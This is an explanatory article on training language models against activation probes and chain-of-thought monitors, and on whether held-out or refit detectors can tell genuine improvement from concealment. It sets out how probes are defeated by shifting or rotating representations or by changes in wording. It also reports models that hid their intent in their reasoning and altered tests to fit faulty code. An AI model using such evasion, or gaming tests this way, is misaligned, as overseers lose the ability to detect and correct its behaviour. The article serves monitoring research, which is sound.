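# Held-out, ensembled and refitted detectors for finding hidden representations after a model is trained against a monitor

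## Why a monitor used in training needs a second check

A language model computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, while it processes text. Researchers can fit small classifiers on these activations to detect properties such as harmfulness or dishonesty. A developer can use such a detector as a safeguard on a finished model, or use it in training by penalising the model whenever the detector's score is high. But once training has pushed the score down, the developer can no longer tell from the score whether the model stopped misbehaving or only stopped setting off the detector.

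*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from ETH Zurich and two institutes in Tübingen, reports an experiment on two small models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no moderation mechanism, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals the researchers had removed. They fitted a detector on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers, froze it, and then fine-tuned each model so that its own answers would score as benign. The training penalty fell to zero, so anyone watching only that number would have called the training a success. But the models were still giving harmful answers. The researchers graded their answers to 100 test prompts with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the average stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of frozen detector they tried.

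Here the judge could resolve the question because harm is visible in the text. Dishonesty is harder to judge from the text, and Wehner and Fritz (2025) use it as their motivating example in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* because the output alone seldom shows whether a model is answering truthfully. The developer then has little evidence beyond a low monitor score and a plausible answer.

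### Probes, thresholds and scores

A language model works in layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one) it passes a vector of numbers from layer to layer, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and in models of the size above it has a few thousand entries. A linear probe takes the vector h at one layer and computes a single score,

z = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction and the score measures how far the activations lie along it. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that labelled examples of the unwanted property score high and the others score low.

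In the Zurich experiment, a positive score z counts as harmful, and the penalty for a token is max(0, 1 + z). The penalty is zero only when z is −1 or lower, which puts the token well on the benign side of the boundary. Fine-tuning updates the model's weights to lower this penalty, while a second term in the objective keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions. Neither term measures whether an answer would help somebody build a weapon. The hope is that making the answer harmless is the easiest way to lower z, but with the frozen probe it evidently was not.

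To use a probe as a monitor, someone has to pick a threshold score above which it flags an answer. A low threshold catches most harmful answers but also flags many harmless ones, so evaluators often fix the false-positive rate first. They choose the threshold that flags, say, 1% of harmless answers, then report recall, the share of harmful answers that score above it. With only 100 harmless answers, a 1% rate depends on a single example, so recall can vary a lot with which answers were sampled.

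The other common metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

How far from 0.5 does a result have to be before it means anything? Suppose the scores carry no information at all. Then every ordering of n₁ bad and n₂ good cases is equally likely, and the measured AUROC scatters around 0.5 with a standard error of

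√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂)).

With 100 cases of each kind, the standard error is 0.041. A probe that scores 0.56 on such a test is about one and a half standard errors above guessing, which is weak evidence that it detects anything. With 250 cases of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.026. The formula applies only near 0.5 and assumes independent cases, so two hundred tokens from one answer don't count as two hundred cases. It also ignores differences between training runs, which can't be measured from a single run. Wehner and Fritz trained with one random seed and warn that their results are noisy.

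Training against a probe can lower its recall without changing its AUROC. For example, a probe might score harmful answers near +2 and harmless ones near −2, with the threshold at 0. If training lowers every score by 3, harmful answers score near −1, and recall at the old threshold drops from almost 100% to almost zero. AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the answers has not changed, so the probe still separates harmful answers from harmless ones as well as before. Wehner and Fritz suspect that something like this happened in some of their runs, and expect a lower threshold to restore much of the lost accuracy. A recall figure therefore means little unless readers know whether the evaluator set the threshold on the old model or the new one.

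### What a falling score can mean

Even when training changes the model's behaviour, as hoped, the new behaviour may not be what the developer wanted, and a score alone won't show this. When the Zurich researchers kept refitting their probe during training, harmful compliance fell, but the models almost never refused. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the checkpoints the researchers selected, and disrupted text made up a large share. In one published example, the retrained Llama model, asked for a bomb-making tutorial, explains that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish and offers a recipe for chicken fajitas.

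A second possibility is relocation, where the model still encodes the concept and acts on it, but in a place or form that the old detector misses. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the two simplest versions as "rotating or dispersing the concept", meaning that the information moves to a different direction in the activations or spreads across many directions.

Removal means that detectors can no longer recover the concept at all. Any claim of removal has to name the class of detectors, since a non-linear probe may find a concept that no linear probe can. Removal also doesn't show how the model will behave, because a model that has lost any readable trace of "harmful" might have stopped producing harm, or it might produce harm without representing it as harmful.

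It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude that misbehaviour continues because a probe can still detect the concept. A model that avoids harmful answers may well need to recognise them. In another of the Zurich examples, the retrained model turned a bomb request into a harmless dessert recipe, and a freshly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that in their most successful runs they could not tell whether training had eliminated toxic reasoning or had made the text non-toxic while leaving toxic representations in place.

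Finally, the text may change so that the same behaviour looks innocent. This matters most when the detector is a language model that reads another model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports such an experiment with models that exploited loopholes in their tasks. Penalising the "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and the models' reasoning no longer revealed the intent. A reader discussing one of the transcripts under Daniel Kokotajlo's 2025 linkpost about the result first suspected a secret code, but mostly dropped the suspicion after rereading it. The transcript was a long and apparently genuine attempt to diagnose a bug, ending with the words "or test adapted to behavior", which meant that the model would alter the test to fit the faulty program.

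A penalised detector's own score cannot separate these cases, so researchers add other detectors. They fit a held-out probe before training and never let its scores influence the training or the choice of model. An ensemble combines the scores of several detectors into one decision, in the hope that a change which fools one will not fool the rest. A refit probe is a new probe fitted to the trained model's activations after training ends.

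### The dispute over training on internals

Some writers think developers should never train on a model's internals, which would make these checks unnecessary. Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes two of them in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He summarised this as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule in 2025, and calls breaking it "the most forbidden technique". Under his rule, developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique used to study that method, because they rely on that technique to find out when the model is misbehaving.

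Yudkowsky's "partly" means that training against a detector yields a mixture of real improvement and concealment, but his argument doesn't give the proportion. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* gives a reason to expect the share of concealment to grow over time. Further capabilities training keeps creating new bad behaviours, training against the detector removes the ones it catches, and after many rounds the remaining ones are those it misses. The post's conditions for allowing training on internals include that developers run their safety evaluations on the version of the model from before that training and keep that version as widely available as the new one. The first condition protects the evaluation, but it means the developer vouches for a model that differs from the one in use.

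In early 2026, the argument became a public dispute over Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* sets out the aim of using interpretability to guide what models learn, and critics accused the company of investing in the forbidden technique. Neel Nanda (2026) defended this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Kokotajlo replied that the real objection was to helping frontier companies train on internals for money, because interpretability tools have to serve as the "held-out test set for alignment". In ordinary machine learning, a held-out test set is data that researchers never train on, because a model's score on its training data overstates how well it performs on new data.

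Another commenter sharpened this reply, arguing that developers who train only on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and, if that fails, the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing further back to check. The commenter also worried about the burden of proof, predicting that companies would assume a useful method causes no obfuscation until somebody showed that it did.

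Nanda replies that all training uses proxies. A human rater's approval is a proxy for good behaviour, and developers optimise against it without much hesitation. Whether a probe score is a worse proxy than a rating is an empirical question. Nanda adds that "interpretability" covers many techniques. If linear probes break, non-linear ones might survive, and if probes for one concept break, probes for another might be fine. The test set that the critics want to protect has also not yet been shown to be useful. "We don't have lie detectors that I trust", he writes, and the use of interpretability in Anthropic's published safety reports still looks experimental to him.

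He also disputes that a model will always find a way around the detector. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, tends to take the easiest route to a lower penalty. The detector has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well on a task. But if an honest solution is also within reach, the detector only has to be harder to defeat than that solution is to learn. This argument seems right, but the outcome then depends on which is easier, and nobody knows how to tell that in advance. In the frozen-probe runs, shifting the activations was the easier route.

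Kokotajlo's point survives most of this because it requires only that a detector give a developer more information if it has not been used in training, not that interpretability be reliable today. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), which on balance favours training on proxies, accepts this and considers which proxies to use in training and which to save for evaluation. A developer can also train by accident on a proxy it meant to save. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some recent models, and had to work out afterwards whether they were still a usable signal. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

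Byrnes fully accepts the case against the technique for today's language models, but describes a design to which it might not apply. In his account of the human brain, beliefs and desires sit in separate systems that learn in different ways. A detector could read the beliefs and feed a reward that trains only the desires, so no gradient would push the beliefs into a form that the detector cannot read. Language models have no such separation, so this defence does not cover the experiments discussed here. Byrnes later added a correction that weakens it further. If the system happens upon a deceptive plan that does not trigger the detector, the reward will still reinforce that plan.

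Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether training against one probe defeats only that probe or every other detector too, which would leave the developer with no independent check. Nanda says he does not know which is true, or even whether training against a frozen probe would stop a newly fitted one from working. In the one setting tested in the Zurich experiment, it did not. After the frozen probe no longer flagged harmful answers, a new linear probe could still separate them from benign ones about as well as on the original models.

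## How training pressure reaches a probe and moves what it reads

In the Zurich experiment, the researchers passed gradients through the frozen probe, so each update moved the model in the direction that lowered the probe's score fastest. A developer can also use the score in training without differentiating it, or compute it on a different copy of the model. These choices determine whether training puts pressure on the activations or on the text, and therefore which kinds of evasion to expect.

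### Four routes from the score to the weights

Suppose a model gives answer y with probability π(y), and a reward R(y) rises as the probe's score falls. A change in the model's weights can raise the average reward in two ways. It can make low-scoring answers more common, or it can lower the score of a given answer by altering the activations that go with it. The gradient of the average reward therefore has two terms:

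∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y)·∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)].

The first term pushes on the text. The second holds the text fixed and pushes on the activations.

Passing gradients through the probe uses the second term. For a linear probe, z = w·h + b, the derivative of the score with respect to the activations is w, whatever the text. The penalty therefore pushes the activations of every penalised token in the same direction, −w. The wording of the answers changes only as a side effect, because the weights that produce the activations also produce the text. In the Zurich version, tokens that already look clearly harmless get no push.

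Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely, normally uses only the first term. The software treats the reward as a plain number and does not differentiate it, even when it comes from a probe on the activations of the student (the model in training). A probe used this way is called "detached". In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda lists training against a detached probe separately from differentiating through the probe. He finds it less concerning, but says he does not know how much harder the probe becomes to break.

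A developer can also use the probe's scores to choose preferred answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the probe ranks them, and training makes the higher-ranked answer more likely relative to the lower-ranked one. The loss depends only on how likely the model is to write each answer, so this method also puts pressure on the text. Wehner and Fritz tried both this method and a direct penalty. They cite Cundy and Gleave, who used lie detectors in preference learning and got either honesty or evasion, depending on the training setup.

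On the last route, a frozen copy of the original model reads the student's answer, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The reward then depends only on the text, so rearranging the student's activations without changing its answer cannot alter the reward, and the second term is exactly zero. This setup is close to an ordinary reward model, a network that scores answers for reinforcement learning. A commenter on Nanda's post observed that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on the last layer of the residual stream.

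### Shifting and rotating the scores

The push along w suggests one simple way a probe can fail. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 2 for harmful answers and −2 for benign ones, and the monitor flags any score above 0. Recall is then Φ(2) = 0.977, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has mean 4 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(4/√2) = 0.998.

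Suppose training lowers every score by 4. Harmful answers then have a mean score of −2, and recall falls to Φ(−2) = 0.023. The AUROC is still 0.998, and moving the threshold to −4 brings recall back to 0.977 without refitting the probe. The shift is also easy to detect from benign examples alone, because their mean score has moved from −2 to −6 and the false-positive rate has dropped from 2.3% to about one in a billion. The abstract of *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, which reports an experiment with the same design as the Zurich one, describes its frozen-probe runs as a shift of this kind.

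A rotation damages the probe differently. Let u be a second direction in the activations, at right angles to w, along which harmful and benign answers look alike at first. If training rotates the activations by an angle θ in the plane of w and u, the distance between the two groups along w falls from 4 to 4·cos θ, and the old probe's AUROC becomes Φ(2√2·cos θ).

| Change to the activations | Recall at threshold 0 | AUROC of old probe | AUROC of refit probe |
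|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Shift of −4 along w | 0.023 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 45° | 0.921 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.841 | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 80° | 0.636 | 0.688 | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.998 |

At 90 degrees, the old probe performs at chance at any threshold. A probe refitted on the new activations separates the groups along u, and its AUROC returns to 0.998. The old probe's AUROC is a poor measure of how far the direction has turned, since the first 45 degrees of rotation lower it by only two points. The full recovery in the last column is a best case, because it requires enough labelled examples to find the new direction and a rotation that preserves the distance between the groups.

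### Rotations that leave the output unchanged

A language model can undergo a rotation like this without any change in its output. Take an invertible matrix A. Multiply every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream by A, and adjust every matrix W that reads from the stream to WA⁻¹. The activations h become Ah, and each reading component computes

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh,

exactly as before. It then writes A times its old contribution, and the sums in the stream stay consistent because A(h₁ + h₂) = Ah₁ + Ah₂. The same A has to serve every layer, since they all add to one stream.

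*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the argument for a single layer and extends it to shifts. If the activations also shift by a constant vector c, the next layer can cancel the shift by subtracting WA⁻¹c from its bias. The next layer's weights also have to change, which can't happen in a frozen model but does happen during fine-tuning.

The old probe now computes w·(Ah), which equals (Aᵀw)·h. In other words, it reads the direction Aᵀw of the original activations, and that direction may say nothing about harm. The probe that matches the new coordinates has weights A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to w, because

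(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h.

The matching probe gives every input exactly its old score. In the worked example, A rotates the plane by 90 degrees and the matching probe is u.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give the same output scores on every input, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map, plus possibly a constant shift, takes the final hidden states of one to those of the other. So if training leaves the outputs unchanged, every linear probe on the last layer has an exact linear counterpart in the trained model. Training can therefore hide a concept from every linear probe at that layer only if it also changes the model's outputs. The theorem does not cover earlier layers, where developers often place their probes.

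Normalisation restricts the choice of A. Transformer layers rescale the residual stream before using it, and many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, do this with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A general A changes the relative lengths of vectors and so changes the result, but rotations and reflections avoid this because they preserve lengths. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision, uses this property to rotate a model's activations without altering its output. For such matrices A⁻ᵀ equals A, so the matching probe is the old probe transformed by the same matrix as the activations. A developer who compressed a model this way and kept the old probe could therefore break the probe without any training.

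RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so a full rotation leaves the model's outputs unchanged only if neighbouring weight matrices absorb the gains. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay separate and move with their coordinates, the only changes that generally preserve the outputs are reordering coordinates and flipping their signs. Training can change the neighbouring matrices, so this restriction does not protect a probe from full rotations.

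LayerNorm, an older design, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Under Sweeney's rule, the only permitted relabellings are then reordering the coordinates and flipping the sign of the whole vector. Permitted relabellings changed the output scores of seven models by at most 0.00013, but independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its scores by 105.8. Adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect on a model with LayerNorm, because the subtraction removes it, but it changes the score of a probe on the raw stream unless the probe's weights sum to zero.

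Training does not necessarily make these changes, even though they don't harm the model's performance. Rotation can make a probe fail only if training pressure or drift actually rotates the model's representations. Sweeney compared several models with others fine-tuned from the same base, and found that 96.2% to 100% of coordinates kept their positions in the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. These models had ordinary fine-tuning, such as for maths or chat, and training with a penalty on a probe could move the coordinates further.

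### Goodfire's probes on a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, used the frozen-copy route to make Google's Gemma 3 12B hallucinate less, meaning state fewer false claims as fact. The model answered about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted nearly five million checkable claims from the answers and, using web search, labelled 23% of them unsupported. The researchers used these labels to fit two monitoring probes, one to locate claims and one to estimate whether a claim is false. Two reward probes grade the model's attempts to repair a false claim, one for corrections and the other for retractions. All four probes use attention to combine information from several tokens, so none is linear.

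During training, the student writes an answer, which is then run through the frozen original model. The monitoring probes use the frozen model's activations to flag suspect claims. A new prompt asks whether to maintain, correct or retract each flagged claim, and the reward probes grade the responses, also from the frozen model's activations. The frozen model also judges the text, so that illegible or vague repairs receive no reward or a small penalty. Training ran for 360 steps.

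Goodfire's headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but much of this does not come from a change in the student. Ten points come from the student making fewer false claims unaided. This looks like a real improvement, because the student made about as many claims as before (63.4 per answer against 63.6). Another 35 points come from inserting the student's repairs into the answer as it writes, which makes the later text more careful, and 13 come from the repairs themselves. Goodfire's article on the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that the untrained model already gets a 24.9% reduction from the effect of inserted repairs on later text. The 58% figure also depends on sampling 32 candidates for each repair and using the reward probes to choose among them.

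After training, 85% of the monitoring probes' flags on the student's own activations were right, and the probes caught 56% of the hallucinations. When the repairs were kept out of the answer, the figures were 88% and 61%, which makes the probes usable as a monitor, though they miss around four in ten hallucinations. The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data from the original model, but there it judged claims that Gemini had already marked out. The two results use different measures and inputs, so they can't show how much training reduced the probes' accuracy. Training also never rewarded the student for lowering these probes' scores, which were used only to select the claims to work on.

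The test of the reward probes is more direct, because training did optimise against them. Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose the best of 32 repairs, once from the frozen model's activations and once from the student's. The success rates were essentially the same, although they ran this comparison on a single seed. So training had not much changed what these probes measure in the student's activations. The comparison would not reveal a repair that the probes scored too highly on both models because of its wording. Manual audits and Gemini's grading of the repairs provide evidence against such errors, but Gemini also supplied the labels used to fit the probes.

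Goodfire concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't support this comparison, because changing the student's representations would not have increased its reward. The paper makes the narrower claim that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe. That claim is fair, since the student could still have evaded the probe by changing its wording, and the researchers accept that further optimisation might change the result.

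If the student's activations rotated but its text stayed the same, its reward would not change, so the frozen copy does not guarantee that probes will keep working on the student. The probes more likely kept working because training changed the weights very little. Training started from the model on which the researchers had fitted the probes and ran for 360 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

### Whether detaching the probe protects it

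Critics of detached probes argue that removing the gradient only slows evasion. Reinforcement learning is designed to improve non-differentiable scores, and it does so very well. If lies that the probe misses get a higher reward than lies it catches, training will eventually produce lies that the probe misses. Critics also argue that a language model's activations are hard to separate from its text, because each word it writes becomes input that affects its later activations.

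Defenders reply that the two procedures change different things in the model. A detached reward discourages actions that set off the probe, but does not train the model to take the same actions with different activations. Byrnes's brain-like design, described in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, relies on a similar idea.

The symmetry allows a test of this because it gives pairs of models that write identical text but have different activations. One such pair is a student and a slightly rotated version of it that scores lower on the probe. If gradients pass through the probe, the rotated version has a lower loss, and training pushes the student towards it. If the probe reads a frozen copy instead, both versions get the same reward, so training doesn't push the student towards the rotated one.

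Critics and defenders disagree about a detached probe on the student's own activations. The critics are right that the stated objective favours the twin, with its hidden representation, because the twin earns a higher average reward. But the update multiplies each reward by ∇log π(y), and the rotation leaves π(y) unchanged for every answer. The update therefore has no component along the rotation, so the defenders are right about what training does.

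Many reinforcement learning methods compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If the reward is proportional to the probe's score and every score falls by 4, as in the worked example, all the rewards rise by the same amount and their differences from the average stay the same. Training therefore does not reinforce this shift, even though it would defeat a frozen probe's threshold. Ordinary training noise can still move the activations, and optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately can add some drift, but neither is aimed at the probe.

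This protection disappears if the developer uses the probe to choose between models. A developer who trains ten versions and keeps the one with the lowest probe score is comparing the models' weights as well as their answers, and will favour the rotated twin.

The symmetry does not apply to evasion through the text, and the critics' case is stronger there. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model's distribution of answers, π₀(y). The ideal result of such training is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β), where R(y) is the reward. Suppose one in 10,000 of the original model's answers misbehaves unnoticed and earns a reward 1 higher than each of the others. With β = 0.2, its share rises to about 1.5%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 69%. A short run may stop well before that point, but the fact that an answer is rare at the start gives little protection by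 itself.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, show how fast this can happen. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on a puzzle in which it had to make a target number from three or four given integers. A linear probe predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used the probe's score as the only reward, computing it on a reference copy of the model that they reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round. When training started from the model on which they had fitted the probe, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 in 100 steps, while the average score from an exact checker fell from 0.57 to 0.32. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, the probe score passed 0.95 within 40 steps.

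The second model scored well on the probe through its writing style. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted stock features of careful reasoning, such as "step by step" and numbered steps. At least three of these features appeared in 15% of answers from the model trained on the exact checker and 100% of answers from the model trained on the probe. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the probe-trained model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84. The probe had learned to associate this style with correctness, and training on the probe then produced the style without correct arithmetic.

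They also report that, after training, pushing the first model's activations along the probe's direction raised accuracy by 8 points more than pushing them in a random direction. Before training, the difference was close to zero. With about a hundred test problems, 8 points is at most about two standard errors, so this is weak evidence that training changed how the model uses the direction.

No gradient passed through the probe in any of Yeung and Ramaswamy's runs, although they attribute the failure to the policy's "gradient access" to it. The runs differed in how much of the reward the probe controlled. When they multiplied the probe's score by the exact checker's, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1 and the collapse did not occur. It also did not occur when the probe only chose which four of eight answers to train on and the checker set the reward. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases,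 but not significantly in their more conservative analysis.

Goodfire's result probably differs from this one because its student had an easier honest option. It could retract a claim it doubted, and the judge ensured that it gained nothing from empty repairs. The small model couldn't get the arithmetic right just by choosing to. But the two experiments also differ in many other ways, including model size and the kind of probe.

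Evasion through text may also work against more detectors. A commenter under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guessed that reinforcement learning would defeat more probes than a differentiated penalty would. This is plausible because new wording changes the input to every detector, whereas a shift along w does not affect a probe at right angles to w.

A developer can tell whether training has moved the activations or changed the text by scoring the trained model's answers twice, once on its own activations and once on the original model's. If the score is low only on the trained model, the activations have moved, and a new threshold or a refit probe may repair the monitor. If it is low on both, the text has changed, and somebody has to check whether the answers are actually better.

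## Probes kept out of training

A probe is held out if the developer would have ended up with the same model whatever the probe's scores had been. Leaving the probe out of the training loss is not enough, because the developer might still use its scores to pick a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), set the strength of a penalty, or decide when to stop training. Each of these choices, like a choice between finished models, can favour the kind of rotated twin described above.

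A developer can check for such influence by replacing the probe's scores with random numbers and seeing whether any reward, setting or choice of checkpoint changes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests a similar test for the chain of thought, in which the developer alters only the reasoning in some training episodes and checks whether the reward changes. The article responds to an error that exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

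Redwood estimates that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the fault, if the reader knew what to look for. If a fault affects 8% of inputs, the chance of missing it in 100 random draws is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But a previous error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the same audit would miss a fault that rare at least 99% of the time.

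### What has to stay separate

The developer has to fix the held-out probe's weights before training starts, using examples that were not used to fit the penalised probe or train the model. Two probes fitted on the same examples learn the same chance patterns in them, so a change in the model that defeats one probe will probably defeat the other.

Fresh samples from the same source only partly solve this, because the source may contain a shortcut that lets a probe score well without detecting its target. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes probes that look for malicious instructions planted in material an AI agent reads. Their median AUROC over six models was 0.99 in the standard evaluation but 0.87 when they had to tell each attack from a matched clean version, which suggests that they had partly learned what kind of conversation tends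 to contain an attack. A second probe fitted on new samples from the same source would probably have learned the same thing. For a more independent test, the researchers fitted probes on data from two of four applications, such as banking and Slack, and tested them on the other two.

The choice of layer also matters, because a developer who tries every layer on the trained model and reports the best one is using that model to select the probe. In the prompt-injection work, the researchers chose each probe's layer using scores on a reserved 20% of that probe's fitting data. Most layers scored close to 1.0, so they considered those within 0.005 of the best and took the one nearest the middle of the model. Even when the layer is chosen fairly, a held-out probe at the same layer as the penalised probe reads the same vectors that the penalty acts on.

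So a probe can have no influence on training and still be a poor check. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats being held out as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the evaluation detectors' failures overlap with those of the training detectors. The simplest kind of failure is a shift in the activations. If w and v are the weights of the penalised and held-out probes, both scaled to length 1, moving the activations by −s along w changes the held-out score by −s·(w·v), where w·v is the cosine of the angle between w and v. In the earlier example, harmful answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the shift is 4. With a cosine of 0.25, the held-out probe's scores fall by 1 and its recall drops from 0.977 to 0.841. With a cosine of 0.9, the scores fall by 3.6 and recall drops to 0.055. The AUROC doesn't change in either case.

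### Reading a drop, or the lack of one

If a held-out probe's AUROC falls during training, the concept may have moved away from the direction the probe reads, but the bad answers may also have changed. Training that removes the blatant cases leaves the borderline ones, which any probe separates less well. Ordinary fine-tuning can also disturb the activations, even without a detector. To tell these explanations apart, a developer needs a control run with the same data and number of steps but no monitor penalty, and should compare how far AUROC falls in each run.

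If the AUROC holds steady, the probe's direction still carries the concept. Wehner and Fritz read a high held-out AUROC as a sign that the model "has genuinely altered its representations" and has not just learned to fool the training probes. The claim about altered representations seems backwards, because an old probe keeps working when the representation it reads has stayed roughly where it was. The model's behavior could still have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

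How much a steady AUROC rules out depends on the size of the test. For a true AUROC of A, with n₁ bad and n₂ good cases, the usual approximation to the squared standard error is

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n₁n₂),

which at A = 0.5 gives the formula used earlier. With A = 0.90 and 250 cases of each kind, the standard error is 0.014. The difference between two such measurements, before and after training, has a standard error of 0.020 if their errors are independent. A measured change of zero is therefore still compatible with a real drop of about 0.04.

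Redwood Research draws a similarly limited conclusion from OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought. OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can read the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood calls this moderately strong evidence because it rules out a huge and easily measured effect. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unaffected, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

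### Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment

Wehner and Fritz compared probes used in training, held-out probes and refit probes on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training. They asked the model to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of public online comments, and a RoBERTa-based classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. The original model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of test prompts.

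Each probe, including the two held out of training, was a logistic regression fitted to its own 500 responses, with activations averaged over all tokens of each response. All the probes used layer 20 because validation AUROC was highest there. The held-out probes therefore had different weights and samples from the probes used in training, but the same layer, data source and labeller. The weights of ten probes fitted this way had an average cosine of only 0.25. With so few examples and so many coordinates, many different directions fit about equally well.

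In the first set of runs they trained on preferred answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each of 10,000 prompts the original model wrote five responses, and a scorer marked the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. The scorer was the text classifier, a single probe, or the average of ten probes. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

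−log σ(β·[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities under the current and the original model, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β was 0.1. The probe had finished its work before training started, using the original model's activations.

The second set of experiments aimed to let a model learn from unfiltered data without becoming more toxic. It used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict given text, on 10,000 toxic comments. The loss included the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe assigned to the activations, and gradients passed through the probe. When there were ten probes, training used one at a time in rotation, which had worked best in a comparison of ways to combine them.

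| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
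| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Surprisingly, the held-out probes did worst after DPO with the text classifier, which used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores creates an incentive to keep the features the probe uses, because the model has to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. They argue that training with the classifier lacks this incentive because the model has no access to the representations behind the classifier's judgments.

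But in both cases the model receives only pairs of texts, not the probe's representations. A narrower version of the explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, might still hold. The probe's ranking is by construction easy to compute from layer 20, so learning that ranking may reinforce what is already there.

Labelling errors or harder test cases could also explain lower probe scores. The text classifier supplied the labels for measuring toxicity, and in one run it also chose the preferred answers. Training in that run could have favoured responses that the classifier misjudges. If the AUROCs use the classifier's labels too, a probe's score would fall when it correctly disagreed with them. The 11% toxicity figure could be wrong for the same reason. If this training also removed more of the blatant cases, the remaining ones would be harder for any probe to detect. Grading the final responses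 with a different classifier, or by hand, would help to test these explanations.

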